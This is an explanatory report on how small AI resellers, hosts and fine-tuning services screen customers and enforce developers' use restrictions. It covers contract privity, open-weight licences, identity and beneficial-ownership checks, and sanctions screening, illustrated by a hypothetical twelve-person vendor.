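# How small AI vendors screen customers and enforce use restrictions on resold models

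## Who sells access to models they did not build

An AI model often reaches its users through companies that had no part in training it. Some resell access to a model that another firm runs. Others run a published model on their own machines, adapt one to a client's data, or build an app that calls one. All of them take on customers the model's developer has never dealt with, so they must decide for themselves, at least in part, whom to accept and what to let each customer do.

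### From developer to end user

The chain begins with the model developer, which trains the model and sets the first terms for its use. Anthropic develops Claude, for example, and Alibaba develops Qwen. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself and sells only access to the model, so Claude is a closed model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models for anyone to download, so those models are open-weight.

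Customers' software reaches a running model through an application programming interface (API), which *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes as a channel for plugging software directly into a model. A program sends a prompt over the internet and receives the model's reply, and the seller charges by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each request includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The key does not identify a person, and anyone with a copy can use it.

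The customer who holds the account and the end user who sends the request are often different people. For example, a nurse might type a question into her hospital's rota assistant. The hospital bought the assistant from a software firm, which buys model access from a reseller, which buys it from the developer. The developer may well have rules about what the nurse can ask, but only the hospital knows her name.

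Fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of examples, complicates the chain further because it changes the model's weights. An insurer might use it to teach a model its claims categories. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that someone else could use the same technique to override a developer's safety training, such as training to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A vendor that offers fine-tuning can therefore end up serving a model whose behaviour the original developer never tested.

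### Four businesses

An aggregator offers many developers' models through one API and one bill. The best-documented case is OpenRouter, which started in early 2023. A new customer signs up with a Google or GitHub account or a MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, buys credits and receives a key. OpenRouter then passes the customer's requests to more than 80 providers that run the models. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) allow single credit purchases from $5 to $25,000. Younger firms are entering the same business, including TrustedRouter, which *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes as part of "a growing crop of model-routing firms".

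Many of the providers behind an aggregator are inference hosts, such as Together AI, Novita and Phala, which run trained models on their own or rented chips and sell the output. A host of open-weight models runs a downloaded copy, so the developer cannot access the host's machines or turn the model off. The developer's control over the host comes from the licence attached to the weights.

Amazon's cloud business is not a small vendor, but its model service, Bedrock, shows the contractual difference clearly. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude there, and the buyer agrees to Anthropic's terms. Amazon itself sells the Qwen models and refers the buyer to the licences on the weights. A customer who uses both through one account is therefore buying from two companies.

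Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train an existing model further on their own data. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow customers to upload datasets, fine-tune third-party models, run the results on the company's servers and, for certain open models, download the modified weights. The company reserves the right to monitor what customers do but expressly accepts no obligation to do so.

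The last kind of business builds a product on someone else's API. It is the most common kind and the hardest to see from outside. OpenRouter features Replit, a tool for making apps, and the coding assistant Kilo Code among more than 250,000 apps that use its service. Developers generally want this kind of customer. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock permit a customer "to power products and services" for its own users, but forbid reselling unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. A coding assistant that calls Claude is plainly a product, and a website that passes prompts straight to Claude under a new price list is plainly resale, but a business can fall anywhere between the two, and the contracts do not always make clear which rule applies. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer make the service available to its own end customers, but also forbids the customer to resell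 it or allow any third party to use it. The agreement's list of definitions does not include reselling.

The table shows the position of each business. "Can read" means that the company has technical access to the text of a request, regardless of what it has promised about looking at it or keeping it.

| Business | Who knows the customer's identity | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off access | Whose terms apply |
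|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator (OpenRouter) | The aggregator, as far as its sign-up and payment data go | The aggregator, the firm that runs the model, and any firm in between | The aggregator, for any of its models; the developer, for its own closed model | The aggregator's, plus separate terms for each model |
| Inference host (Together) | The host, or the aggregator if the customer came through one | The host, and any aggregator in front of it | The host; the developer cannot disable a downloaded copy | The host's, plus the licence on the weights |
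| Fine-tuning service (Thinking Machines Lab) | The service | The service, while the model runs on its servers; after a download, only whoever runs the copy | The service, but only for what it still hosts | The service's, plus the terms of the underlying model |
| Product builder (Kilo Code) | The builder knows its users; its API supplier knows the builder | The builder and every supplier behind it | The builder, for one user; a supplier, for the whole product | The builder's for its users, plus its suppliers' terms |

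The column on who can read requests is the least certain of the four, because a vendor may not know how long its own chain is. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Moore's team at the security company Dragos tested this in 2026. The team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing unique planted credentials, so any attempt to use the credentials would show that someone had read that prompt. The team found intruders copying requests at three hosting companies. None of the three had noticed until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

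A Chinese-language digest of the OpenRouter incidents, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that requests sent through an aggregator often pass through more than one forwarding layer, and that every layer can see the whole prompt and reply. The Chinese developer MiniMax admitted that its security system had extracted web addresses from some of the requests other firms forwarded to it, and had automatically visited some of those addresses. Some of these requests were labeled "zero data retention", which is supposed to mean that nobody routinely stores the text after processing it. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers. It was also checking network paths for places where providers might be passing requests on to third parties, because it did not have a complete picture of its own suppliers.

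### Aggregators and relays

A relay is an unauthorised reseller that forwards other people's requests through accounts it controls. Its software can be indistinguishable from an aggregator's. Qian, who studied the relays that sell Claude to users in China at as little as a tenth of the official price, concedes that the set-up sounds functionally identical to OpenRouter's. She distinguishes the two by contract and accountability, since legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under agreements with the developers, while relays exist to get around the developers' restrictions.

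The agreement gives Anthropic a company to contact if it objects to something that arrives through an authorised aggregator. OpenRouter reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to a model when the developer asks, and can demand information from customers to confirm that they are complying with the model's terms. When requests come through a relay, the developer sees the relay's address instead of the user's and can do little except ban the account, after which the relay switches to another.

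Authorisation does not mean that anybody knows more about the end user. An aggregator that signs people up with an email address may know no more about them than a relay does. The aggregator tries to pass on the country each request came from, but OpenRouter disclaims responsibility when the country is wrong. An honest aggregator's approval also does not extend to its customers, any of whom could use an account to run a relay. OpenRouter forbids its customers to resell API access, and Thinking Machines Lab forbids its customers to buy or sell API keys without its consent.

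### What makes a vendor small

Here, a small vendor is a firm that sells access to models, or services built on them, but is neither a leading model developer nor one of the largest cloud companies. The term describes a firm's position in the supply chain and is a poor guide to its revenue or reach. When OpenRouter agreed to join the payments company Stripe in August 2026, it called itself a "90-person startup" and counted more than 10 million developers and companies as users, or over 100,000 per employee (OpenRouter, 2026). The reported price was $7.5 billion (Riley, 2026), and the Chinese outlet DoNews reported on 12 November that the merger was complete. OpenRouter is a small vendor because it does not control the main models it sells, but it can now draw on Stripe's experience with fraud, which a firm of twelve people cannot.

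Most of what outsiders can learn about small vendors concerns the largest of them, and even that information is limited. Williams and colleagues found that research on regulating AI models had concentrated on the original developers. Their own paper, written partly to fill that gap, covers firms that modify models but not firms that use them without modifying them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, surveys the rules of 30 developers but does not cover how resellers apply those rules.

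The vendors have little reason to publish figures on their own enforcement. They publish their terms because customers have to accept them, but a count of the accounts they closed or the abusers they missed would mostly help competitors and abusers. Even after the Dragos findings, OpenRouter did not name the three providers it had removed, and it noted that some affected providers had posted nothing publicly.

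### An invented vendor with twelve employees

The public record is patchy, so a hypothetical company, Marlpit, helps show what a practice would demand of a very small firm. Marlpit has twelve employees, a US office and about 400 business customers, who sign up with a work email address and a bank card. Nobody works on compliance full time; the operations manager reviews new accounts and also sends the invoices. One customer's chatbot for independent pharmacies has 30,000 end users, who are unknown to Marlpit.

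Marlpit resells a closed model with the developer's written approval, forwarding customers' requests under its own API key. It also sells access to an open-weight model that it hosts on rented chips. Lastly, it sells fine-tuning of that model on customers' data and lets them download the result.

Marlpit's ability to detect and stop abuse depends on the product. Requests to the closed model pass through both Marlpit and the developer, so either can spot abuse, but the developer sees a single key for all 400 customers and could cut them all off because of one customer's conduct. The developer of the hosted model sees none of the requests and will not step in, which leaves enforcement to Marlpit. Once a customer has downloaded a fine-tuned model, Marlpit cannot see the requests or stop them.

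Suppose a company whose owner is under sanctions opens an account with Marlpit and uses the closed model to translate invoices. No filter on prompts would catch this, because nothing in the requests looks wrong. To find the problem, Marlpit has to do some know-your-customer (KYC) work. The term comes from banking and means establishing and checking who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it wants the service for. Marlpit learns something from an email address, but it doesn't prove much. At the stricter end, Anthropic began in April 2026 to ask selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian.

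Suppose someone using the pharmacy chatbot asks it for help writing ransomware. Even a perfect identity check would have approved the pharmacy firm, because the firm is what it claims to be. The acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a service, covers this kind of request, but Marlpit can apply it only if it has some way of noticing what people ask for.

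Developers write separate rules for who can use a model and how they can use it. The terms AWS publishes for Claude, for example, require customers to comply with both Anthropic's policy on supported countries and regions and its usage policy. Marlpit can do most of its checks on a customer's location and ownership when an account opens, although both can change later. Compliance with the usage policy depends on every request, including those from the 30,000 people who use the pharmacy chatbot.

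## Which restrictions apply and whom they bind

A customer of a small vendor usually has to follow rules written by several companies. The pharmacy chatbot that runs on Marlpit's service, for example, may be subject to the developer's policy, a licence on the model's weights and Marlpit's own policy. Whether a company can enforce any of these against the chatbot firm or its users depends mostly on which terms each of them agreed to.

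### Four sources of restriction

The developer's acceptable use policy binds customers when a contract incorporates it, as the terms that AWS publishes for Claude do.

Pass-down terms require a vendor to impose the developer's restrictions on its own customers. The terms themselves add no rules about malware or weapons. For example, DataRobot sells a platform for building AI applications, and its *AI Policy* requires anyone who uses another provider's model through the platform to follow that provider's terms as if they had gone to the provider directly.

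The licence on open weights gives permission to copy, modify and run a model. Some of these licences restrict what people may use the model for.

Lastly, the vendor's own policy covers everything the vendor sells, and it can be the strictest of the four. Vercel is a web-hosting company that also runs an aggregator called AI Gateway. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to use AI services for clinical practice or to process health information that US privacy law protects. Together AI bars customers from sending it medical or financial information "of any nature". Thinking Machines Lab also excludes legally protected health information, although any conflicting enterprise agreement overrides its standard terms. The pharmacy chatbot could break all three vendors' rules in ordinary use, even if the model's developer had no objection.

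Customers may have to look in several places to find all the restrictions that apply to them. Vercel's (2026) AI policy contains few prohibitions. It refers readers to the acceptable use policy for those, and separate licence notices cover AI Gateway's outside models. *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), published by the code editor company Zed, lists seven outside companies whose policies may apply to Zed's users. Two of them, OpenRouter and Vercel, pass on the terms of still more companies.

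### Why a contract stops at its parties

In general, a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. Suppose a user of the pharmacy chatbot asks for help writing ransomware, and the request goes through Marlpit to the closed model. The developer has a contract with Marlpit, Marlpit has one with the chatbot firm, and the chatbot firm may have one with the user. The developer can suspend Marlpit for breaking its terms, but it normally cannot sue the user for breaking its usage policy, because the user never agreed to that policy.

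Anthropic's terms on Bedrock require the customer "and its Users" to comply with Anthropic's policies, but only the customer makes that promise. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic can suspend the customer's access. If someone sues Anthropic over what the user did, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any resulting judgment. The contract limits most liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, but that limit does not cover these costs. If one user's conduct led to a claim, a firm that spent $5,000 on Claude in a year could therefore owe much more than that.

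Pass-down terms get around privity by repeating the same promise in each contract. OpenRouter tells its customers to make their own customers comply with the terms of each model. This works only if every firm in the chain passes the terms on. If the chatbot firm leaves the restriction out of its terms, it breaks its promise to OpenRouter, but a user who ignores the restriction breaks no promise to anyone. Vercel's *AI Product Terms* require customers to give end users separate terms of use and to tell them that the application uses AI, but do not require those terms to repeat the developer's restrictions.

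One exception to privity is the third-party beneficiary, an outsider to whom a contract deliberately gives the right to enforce it. If Marlpit's customer terms gave the developer that right, the developer could enforce them directly against the chatbot firm. Thinking Machines Lab's terms rule this out by stating that the agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries. A developer can also contract directly with the vendor's customers, as Anthropic does on Bedrock. Some laws apply to people regardless of what they signed. For example, using ransomware is a crime whether or not the user accepted a policy against it.

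Thinking Machines Lab and Replicate, a company that hosts models published by others, both deny being a party to the terms of those models. According to Replicate's *Terms of Service* (2026), those terms are exclusively between the customer and the outside provider. Both companies nevertheless forbid their customers to violate such terms, so a breach of the developer's licence is also a breach of the vendor's contract. The vendor can then close the account without relying on any right of the developer's, though neither contract promises the developer that it will.

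It is less clear whether the customer has made a contract with the developer, even if the vendor claims so in its own terms, because the customer may never have seen the developer's terms. OpenRouter links to each model's terms but acknowledges that some links may be incorrect or missing, and it treats continued use as acceptance when a developer changes its terms. To enforce its terms in court, a developer would probably have to show that the customer had fair notice of them.

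### Comparing vendors' terms

The table compares the standard terms that seven companies offer customers. Negotiated agreements can differ. A customer could be a small vendor such as Marlpit or a firm that builds a product.

| Terms | Is resale allowed? | Does the customer answer for its end users? | What must the customer do about a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through Bedrock | Only with Anthropic's express approval; customers may power their own products | Yes, including for legal claims over users' policy violations | Cooperate with requests for information; report a compromised or attacked account. No stated duty to report a user's violation |
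| Cohere, through Bedrock | No; customers may build applications | Yes; a user's breach counts as the customer's | Notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting off the user |
| OpenRouter | No resale of API access; customers may build products | Yes; the customer is solely responsible for its own customers' violations of model terms | Provide information on request; report compromised credentials. No stated duty to report a user's violation |
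| Vercel | No sale of access; customers may offer applications | Yes; the customer is solely responsible for its application | Report a compromised account or malicious activity. No stated duty to report a user's policy violation |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No; customers may use the service in their own products | Yes for authorised users; the customer also may not enable others to break the policy | Report stolen passwords and unauthorised account use |
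| Together AI | No, and no offering of the service "on a standalone basis" | No express clause on end users; the customer answers for its content and the output | Promptly report unauthorised access and any known or suspected misuse |
| Replicate | No | Yes for authorised users; their breach counts as the customer's | Report unauthorised account use; an older policy also asks for reports of any violation |

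All seven restrict resale, but they distinguish it from offering a product in different ways. Cohere's terms come closest to a usable test. Only people developing the application may call the model directly, and end users may reach it only through the finished application. Together AI's ban on standalone offerings suggests a similar distinction. Vercel's documents are harder to reconcile because the acceptable use policy forbids customers to make its services available to any third party, while the AI Product Terms set conditions for applications that do roughly that. Presumably an application is acceptable and bare access is not, but the policy does not define the difference.

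A small firm may have to ask the developer what kinds of resale are allowed. In *Confirming resale/reseller policy scope for the Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone building a service called Gate Forge asked whether it could hold its own Gemini key and charge users a markup. The poster had found a restriction in Google's terms on reselling certain search-based results, but no general ban on reselling the model's ordinary replies. Most contracts in the table specify whether this kind of resale is allowed.

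Most of these companies make customers responsible for their users but do not require customers to report their users' violations (last column). Cohere is the clear exception. When a customer uses Cohere's models through a marketplace such as Bedrock, Cohere generally receives only usage data such as volume, not the prompts or replies, so it would struggle to find a violation unless the customer reported it. Together AI requires customers to report misuse in terms broad enough to cover an end user's conduct, but the clause mainly concerns security and does not mention end users.

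Reporting can also hurt the firm that does it. Cohere's terms treat a user's breach as the customer's own, so a customer that reports a user is also reporting itself. Marlpit would have to weigh that risk against the chance that nobody upstream would otherwise notice. Replicate's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in a version from 2025 or earlier, asks customers to report any violation they learn about but does not promise lenient treatment to those who do.

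None of these documents reveals everything a developer demands of an authorised reseller. OpenRouter's public terms set out its customers' obligations to it, but OpenRouter's own obligations to Anthropic or Google are in agreements it does not publish. The public terms do show that customers bear much of the risk. For example, if a developer asks OpenRouter to suspend a customer, the customer must contact the developer to resolve the matter, even if the customer has no account with that developer.

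### When the customer brings its own key

Some aggregators let customers supply a key from their own accounts with a developer, which is known as "bring your own key". The aggregator still routes the requests, but the developer bills the customer directly. Zed's policies apply whether Zed hosts the service or the user connects their own account. OpenRouter makes enterprise customers solely responsible for violations of model terms, with no exception for those who bring a key.

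The developer already has a contract with the customer, so it does not need pass-down terms to bind the customer. It can ask the customer for information or suspend the account without affecting the aggregator's other business, which would not be possible with Marlpit's shared key. The aggregator loses some of its power, because if it refuses to route the requests, the customer can take the same key straight to the developer.

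The aggregator's own rules still apply. OpenRouter's ordinary terms forbid red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) without its written approval, so a security researcher with the developer's permission would need OpenRouter's as well.

Sharing an API key with an aggregator may breach OpenAI's business terms, which prohibit customers from making "account access credentials available to third parties". On a strict reading, the key is such a credential and the aggregator is a third party. OpenAI may well mean passwords, or may tolerate the practice, but a careful customer would want that in writing. The same terms hold the customer responsible for end users who arrive through its application. Bringing a key therefore gives the developer a direct contract with the pharmacy firm, but not with the firm's 30,000 users.

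### A host with a permissive licence

Suppose instead that Marlpit hosts one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and sell copies if they keep certain notices. The licence does not prohibit any particular use of the model. Alibaba can set rules for customers of its own API, but those rules do not apply to the copy of the weights that Marlpit downloaded.

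Marlpit's own policy is then the only contractual limit on what its customers do with the model, apart from any rules imposed by the company that rents it chips. If Marlpit has no policy, only the law applies. Its customers' obligations also depend on which host they choose. Replicate, for example, forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An employer that let Qwen reject job applicants without human involvement would probably break that rule. Together AI has no such rule, but its terms would require the employer to keep birth dates and other sensitive personal data out of the prompts.

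Together AI's terms say that a model's own terms prevail if the two conflict. Apache 2.0 permits every lawful use of a model, but it probably does not override Together's restrictions, because a licence to use the weights does not oblige any company to run them for every purpose. A customer can therefore comply with both documents. The customer can also download the model and run it elsewhere, so a host's policy can keep a determined user off the host's machines but cannot stop that user from running the model.

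### A host with a restrictive licence

Other open-weight licences do limit use, but they place different obligations on hosts. Google's terms for Gemma 3 count offering the model through an API as distribution, and they require distributors to pass Google's use restrictions down to users in an enforceable agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates an acceptable use policy that bars the licensee from using the model for listed purposes or allowing others to do so. A company that hosts Llama 4 can therefore break its licence by knowingly serving a prohibited use, even if its customer has no agreement with Meta. Google released the next generation, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0 instead of its own terms.

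Whether a developer can enforce such terms against strangers depends partly on copyright. A copyright owner can act against anyone who copies a work without permission, even without a contract. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because an automated process produces them rather than a human author. If that is right, the developer must rely mainly on contract and again faces the problem of privity. It may have a good claim against the host that accepted its licence but a poor one against a host that got a modified copy from someone else.

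The restrictions often disappear as people copy and modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, derive from one another. It found that licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, often in violation of the original licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li, Adams and colleagues, 2025) followed models into the software projects that use them and found that, in 35.5% of the transitions from model to application, the project dropped the restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence.

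A new label does not cancel the original licence terms. These figures count licence labels, not harmful uses, but mislabelling could still seriously affect a small host. Marlpit might download a fine-tuned Llama model that its uploader had labelled "MIT", a permissive licence much like Apache 2.0, and see no reason to pass Meta's policy on to its customers. To find the mistake, someone at Marlpit would have to trace the model back to Llama. The company has twelve employees, so that job would probably fall to the operations manager.

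Public examples of developers enforcing these licences are scarce, and the best known concerns copying rather than harmful use. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial work, and the weights soon leaked. Meta sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright notice against a project that helped people download them. The notice dealt with that project, but copies of the weights continued to circulate.

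### Cursor, Kimi and Fireworks

A dispute in March 2026 concerned a licensed model that had passed through an intermediary. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Within a day, a user found a model identifier containing Kimi's name in Cursor's API traffic. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi, and said that most of the computing power behind the final model had gone into Cursor's own training.

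Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence permits commercial use, but a product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Press reports put Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, but its interface did not display the name. On the public licence alone, that looked like a breach, and a Moonshot employee publicly questioned Cursor's compliance in a post that later disappeared.

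But Cursor had obtained the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and sells the means to train them further. Cursor said it was complying through its agreement with Fireworks. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said Cursor's access through Fireworks was part of an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have credited Kimi from the start.

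Moonshot's statement weakens the claim that Cursor broke the licence. A developer can offer the same weights to the public on one set of terms and to a business partner on another, and the partner's terms may waive the duty to display the name. The companies did not publish their agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fireworks imposed the same condition on Cursor, replaced it or had permission to drop it. The episode is therefore weak evidence either way about whether licence terms still apply when a model is supplied through an intermediary. The possible violation came to light because a user noticed a name that Cursor had left in its traffic.

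A smaller host would have a different problem with this condition, because the threshold depends on the revenue and audience of the product, not those of the company running the model. If Marlpit hosted Kimi K2.5 under the public licence, it could easily copy the condition into its customer terms. But to know whether a customer had to comply, it would need that customer's monthly revenue, which it could not learn from a work email address and a bank card.

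## Customer screening and what each check establishes

Marlpit asks a new customer for a work email address and a bank card. It could also check the customer's location, an identity document, the company's registration and owners, sanctions lists and the purpose of the account. Each check establishes something different, so a customer can pass most of them and still be one that Marlpit has promised a developer not to serve.

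### Contact and payment details

An email check proves that the applicant can read messages sent to an address. An address at a company's own domain suggests some connection with whoever controls the domain, but anyone can register a new domain for a few dollars. A successful card payment proves that a bank accepted the charge. The bank has usually identified its cardholder, but it doesn't share that information with Marlpit, and the card may be stolen or borrowed.

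Many vendors ask only for an email address and a payment method. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies how they identified customers. They had no uniform practice but normally required those two things, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls. OpenRouter accepts a cryptocurrency wallet at sign-up, which proves only that the applicant holds the wallet's secret key.

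Contact details are more useful for linking accounts than for identifying people. If 20 supposedly unrelated companies pay with the same card, Marlpit knows something is wrong even if it cannot name the person behind any of them.

### Location

A vendor usually infers location from the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The address shows where the traffic last came from, which may be a rented server in another country. If the billing address and phone number match that location, Marlpit has reasonable evidence of where its customer is. These checks don't show where the customer's users are, because every question typed into the pharmacy chatbot reaches Marlpit from the chatbot firm's server, whether the user is in Ohio or Pyongyang.

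A developer's regional rules may bar a customer even if the reseller has correctly identified the customer's location. Anthropic's terms exclude certain regions, including China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from those regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the companies operate, and a reseller cannot use an IP address to determine who controls a company.

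### Identity documents

Anthropic's identity check is an example of a stricter procedure. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and says the check usually takes under five minutes. A specialist company, Persona, collects the images. The ID supplies a name and date of birth, and the selfie links them to the person in front of the camera.

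Passing the check proves that a real person with that document took part, but not that the same person will use the account later, has authority to act for a company or has honest intentions. Anthropic's help page lists reasons it might ban an account after verification, including repeated policy violations and opening the account from an unsupported location.

*Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short news digest, reports that Anthropic started these ID checks with selected users in April 2026 and would require them from 8 July on personal accounts when it suspected abuse or underage use. It also reports that the change does not apply to corporate or API customers. If so, the checks cover neither a reseller such as Marlpit nor its customers. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has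 not disclosed what share of users will face them.

OpenAI started with API customers, introducing a "Verified Organization" status in April 2025 that unlocked its advanced models. Applicants needed a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). This limit makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. But the ID check identifies the applicant and provides very little information about the organisation they claim to represent.

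According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI now has separate identity checks for individuals and business checks for companies, and a product may require either or both. The business check can cover the company's legal name, address, tax or registration number and intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and ask for evidence that the applicant is authorized to complete the process.

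A small vendor can rely on a developer's check if its customers have their own accounts with the developer. For example, the software company ax Inc.'s *OpenAI API Organization Authentication* tells customers to complete OpenAI's check themselves, with the ID holder present for the photograph. The vendor never has to handle a passport, but it learns at most that OpenAI approved somebody. This would not work for Marlpit's resale business, because all 400 customers share Marlpit's key and a check on the account holder would verify only Marlpit.

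### Company registration and beneficial owners

An entry in a company register proves that a company exists and usually gives its number and registered address. Many registers are public, so an impostor can copy the entry into an application form. Marlpit would also need evidence linking the applicant to the company, which it could seek by calling a phone number it found independently.

The register may also not show the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, hoped a new US requirement would help. From January 2024, companies registered in the US would have to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, who controlled them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US, and a final rule on the reporting requirement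 took effect on 14 August 2026, according to the source notes in *Distance from the Truth* (2026). The government never opened the records to ordinary businesses, so Marlpit has to ask each customer who owns it, then either believe the answer or demand documents.

Documents do not settle the matter until Marlpit knows how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 51% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 51% of an Irish firm that wants to buy access to Claude. Unrelated investors own the rest. One way to measure the Shanghai company's stake is to multiply the percentages:

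0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601, or about 26%

On that reading, the Shanghai company has a minority stake in the customer. The other reading follows majority control. The Shanghai company can outvote the other owners of the holding company, which can outvote the other owners of the Irish firm, so the Shanghai company controls the customer.

Anthropic's rule covers companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, including those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies based there. It does not specify how to calculate an indirect stake, but its emphasis on control suggests following majority ownership up the chain rather than multiplying the percentages. The US Treasury's guidance on companies owned by people under sanctions is clearer. It follows the chain through each entity in which sanctioned owners hold at least 50%, without multiplying. Under a Commerce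 rule on data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the test is where the customer's "ultimate parent" has its headquarters.

| Rule | Test | Result for the Irish firm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, September 2025 | Control from an unsupported region, including indirect ownership above 50% | Probably barred, because control runs back to Shanghai |
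| US Treasury sanctions rule | Sanctioned owners hold 50% or more in total, following majority-owned entities | Blocked if the Shanghai company is under sanctions; otherwise unaffected |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies | An individual exercises substantial control or owns at least 25% | The provider must identify any such person behind the Shanghai company; it need not refuse the customer |
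| Commerce's November 2026 data-centre rule | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Counts as a Chinese company if nobody stands above the Shanghai company |

The 2024 proposal counts only individuals as beneficial owners, so the Shanghai company itself would not qualify. A person who owned all of it would exceed the 25% threshold even if the provider multiplied the stakes. A person who owned 90% would have a multiplied stake of only 23.4%, but would probably still exercise substantial control.

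If both stakes were exactly 50%, the Treasury rule would apply but Anthropic's "more than 50%" threshold would not be met, although its broader language on control might still apply. The Irish firm's share register would show only a shareholder in Singapore, so Marlpit would also have to ask for the holding company's register to find the Shanghai company.

### Sanctions lists

Sanctions screening checks a customer's name against published government lists. Egan and Heim suggest two US lists: the Treasury's list of people and companies whose assets are blocked, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive certain exports. The lists fall under different laws, so the consequences of a match differ.

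The result of a sanctions search depends on the name the vendor enters. If Marlpit has only an email address, it has almost nothing to compare with the list. If it has a name but no date of birth, it may be unable to tell an innocent customer from a sanctioned person with the same name. A clear result also doesn't rule out that a sanctioned company owns the customer, because a list may name a parent company and omit its subsidiaries. Governments add names all the time, so Marlpit would have to repeat the search after it opened the account.

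### Stated purpose

Asking customers what they want the model for establishes only what they say they will do with it. Egan and Heim concede that companies renting out computing power may struggle to verify such claims, partly because some design their services so that they cannot see customers' data. They suggest comparing the claim with the kind and number of chips the customer orders, since training a model tends to need a different set-up from running one.

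Marlpit has no such orders to inspect when a customer buys model replies, but it can still compare the customer's requests with their stated use. If a firm that signed up to translate invoices starts asking for code to break into servers, Marlpit has a reason to investigate and can cite the false statement if it closes the account.

Sometimes purpose and identity matter only in combination. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a genuine security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so the bank can fix them. An unknown group in North Korea could send the same request. Marlpit would need to confirm that the security firm exists, that the applicant works there and, ideally, that the bank hired it.

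### The customer's customers

All six checks concern the account holder, so even if the pharmacy chatbot firm passes every one, Marlpit still doesn't know who the firm's users are. Marlpit could require the firm to check its users, or ask it to attach a code to each user's requests so that the firm could identify the user later. Either way, Marlpit depends on the firm's honesty and competence.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that existing customer-identification duties establish who the human customer is but nothing about an AI agent acting on the customer's behalf. A company that receives a request from such an agent may not know whether the customer authorised it, what the agent may agree to, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up.

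### The case for KYC at compute providers

Egan and Heim make the most detailed early case for applying KYC to the AI supply chain. They address companies that rent out the computing power used to develop models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of computing power, and more computing power typically produces a more capable model.
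2. Most developers rent it, largely from US cloud companies, because building and running their own data centres is impractical.
3. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total use without looking at its data.
4. If the threshold for checks is high enough, few customers will cross it, and those that do can afford the scrutiny.
5. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.
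6. US law does not oblige cloud companies to verify who these customers are.

They conclude that the government should make providers identify customers above the threshold and their beneficial owners, keep records, and report customers that match official high-risk profiles.

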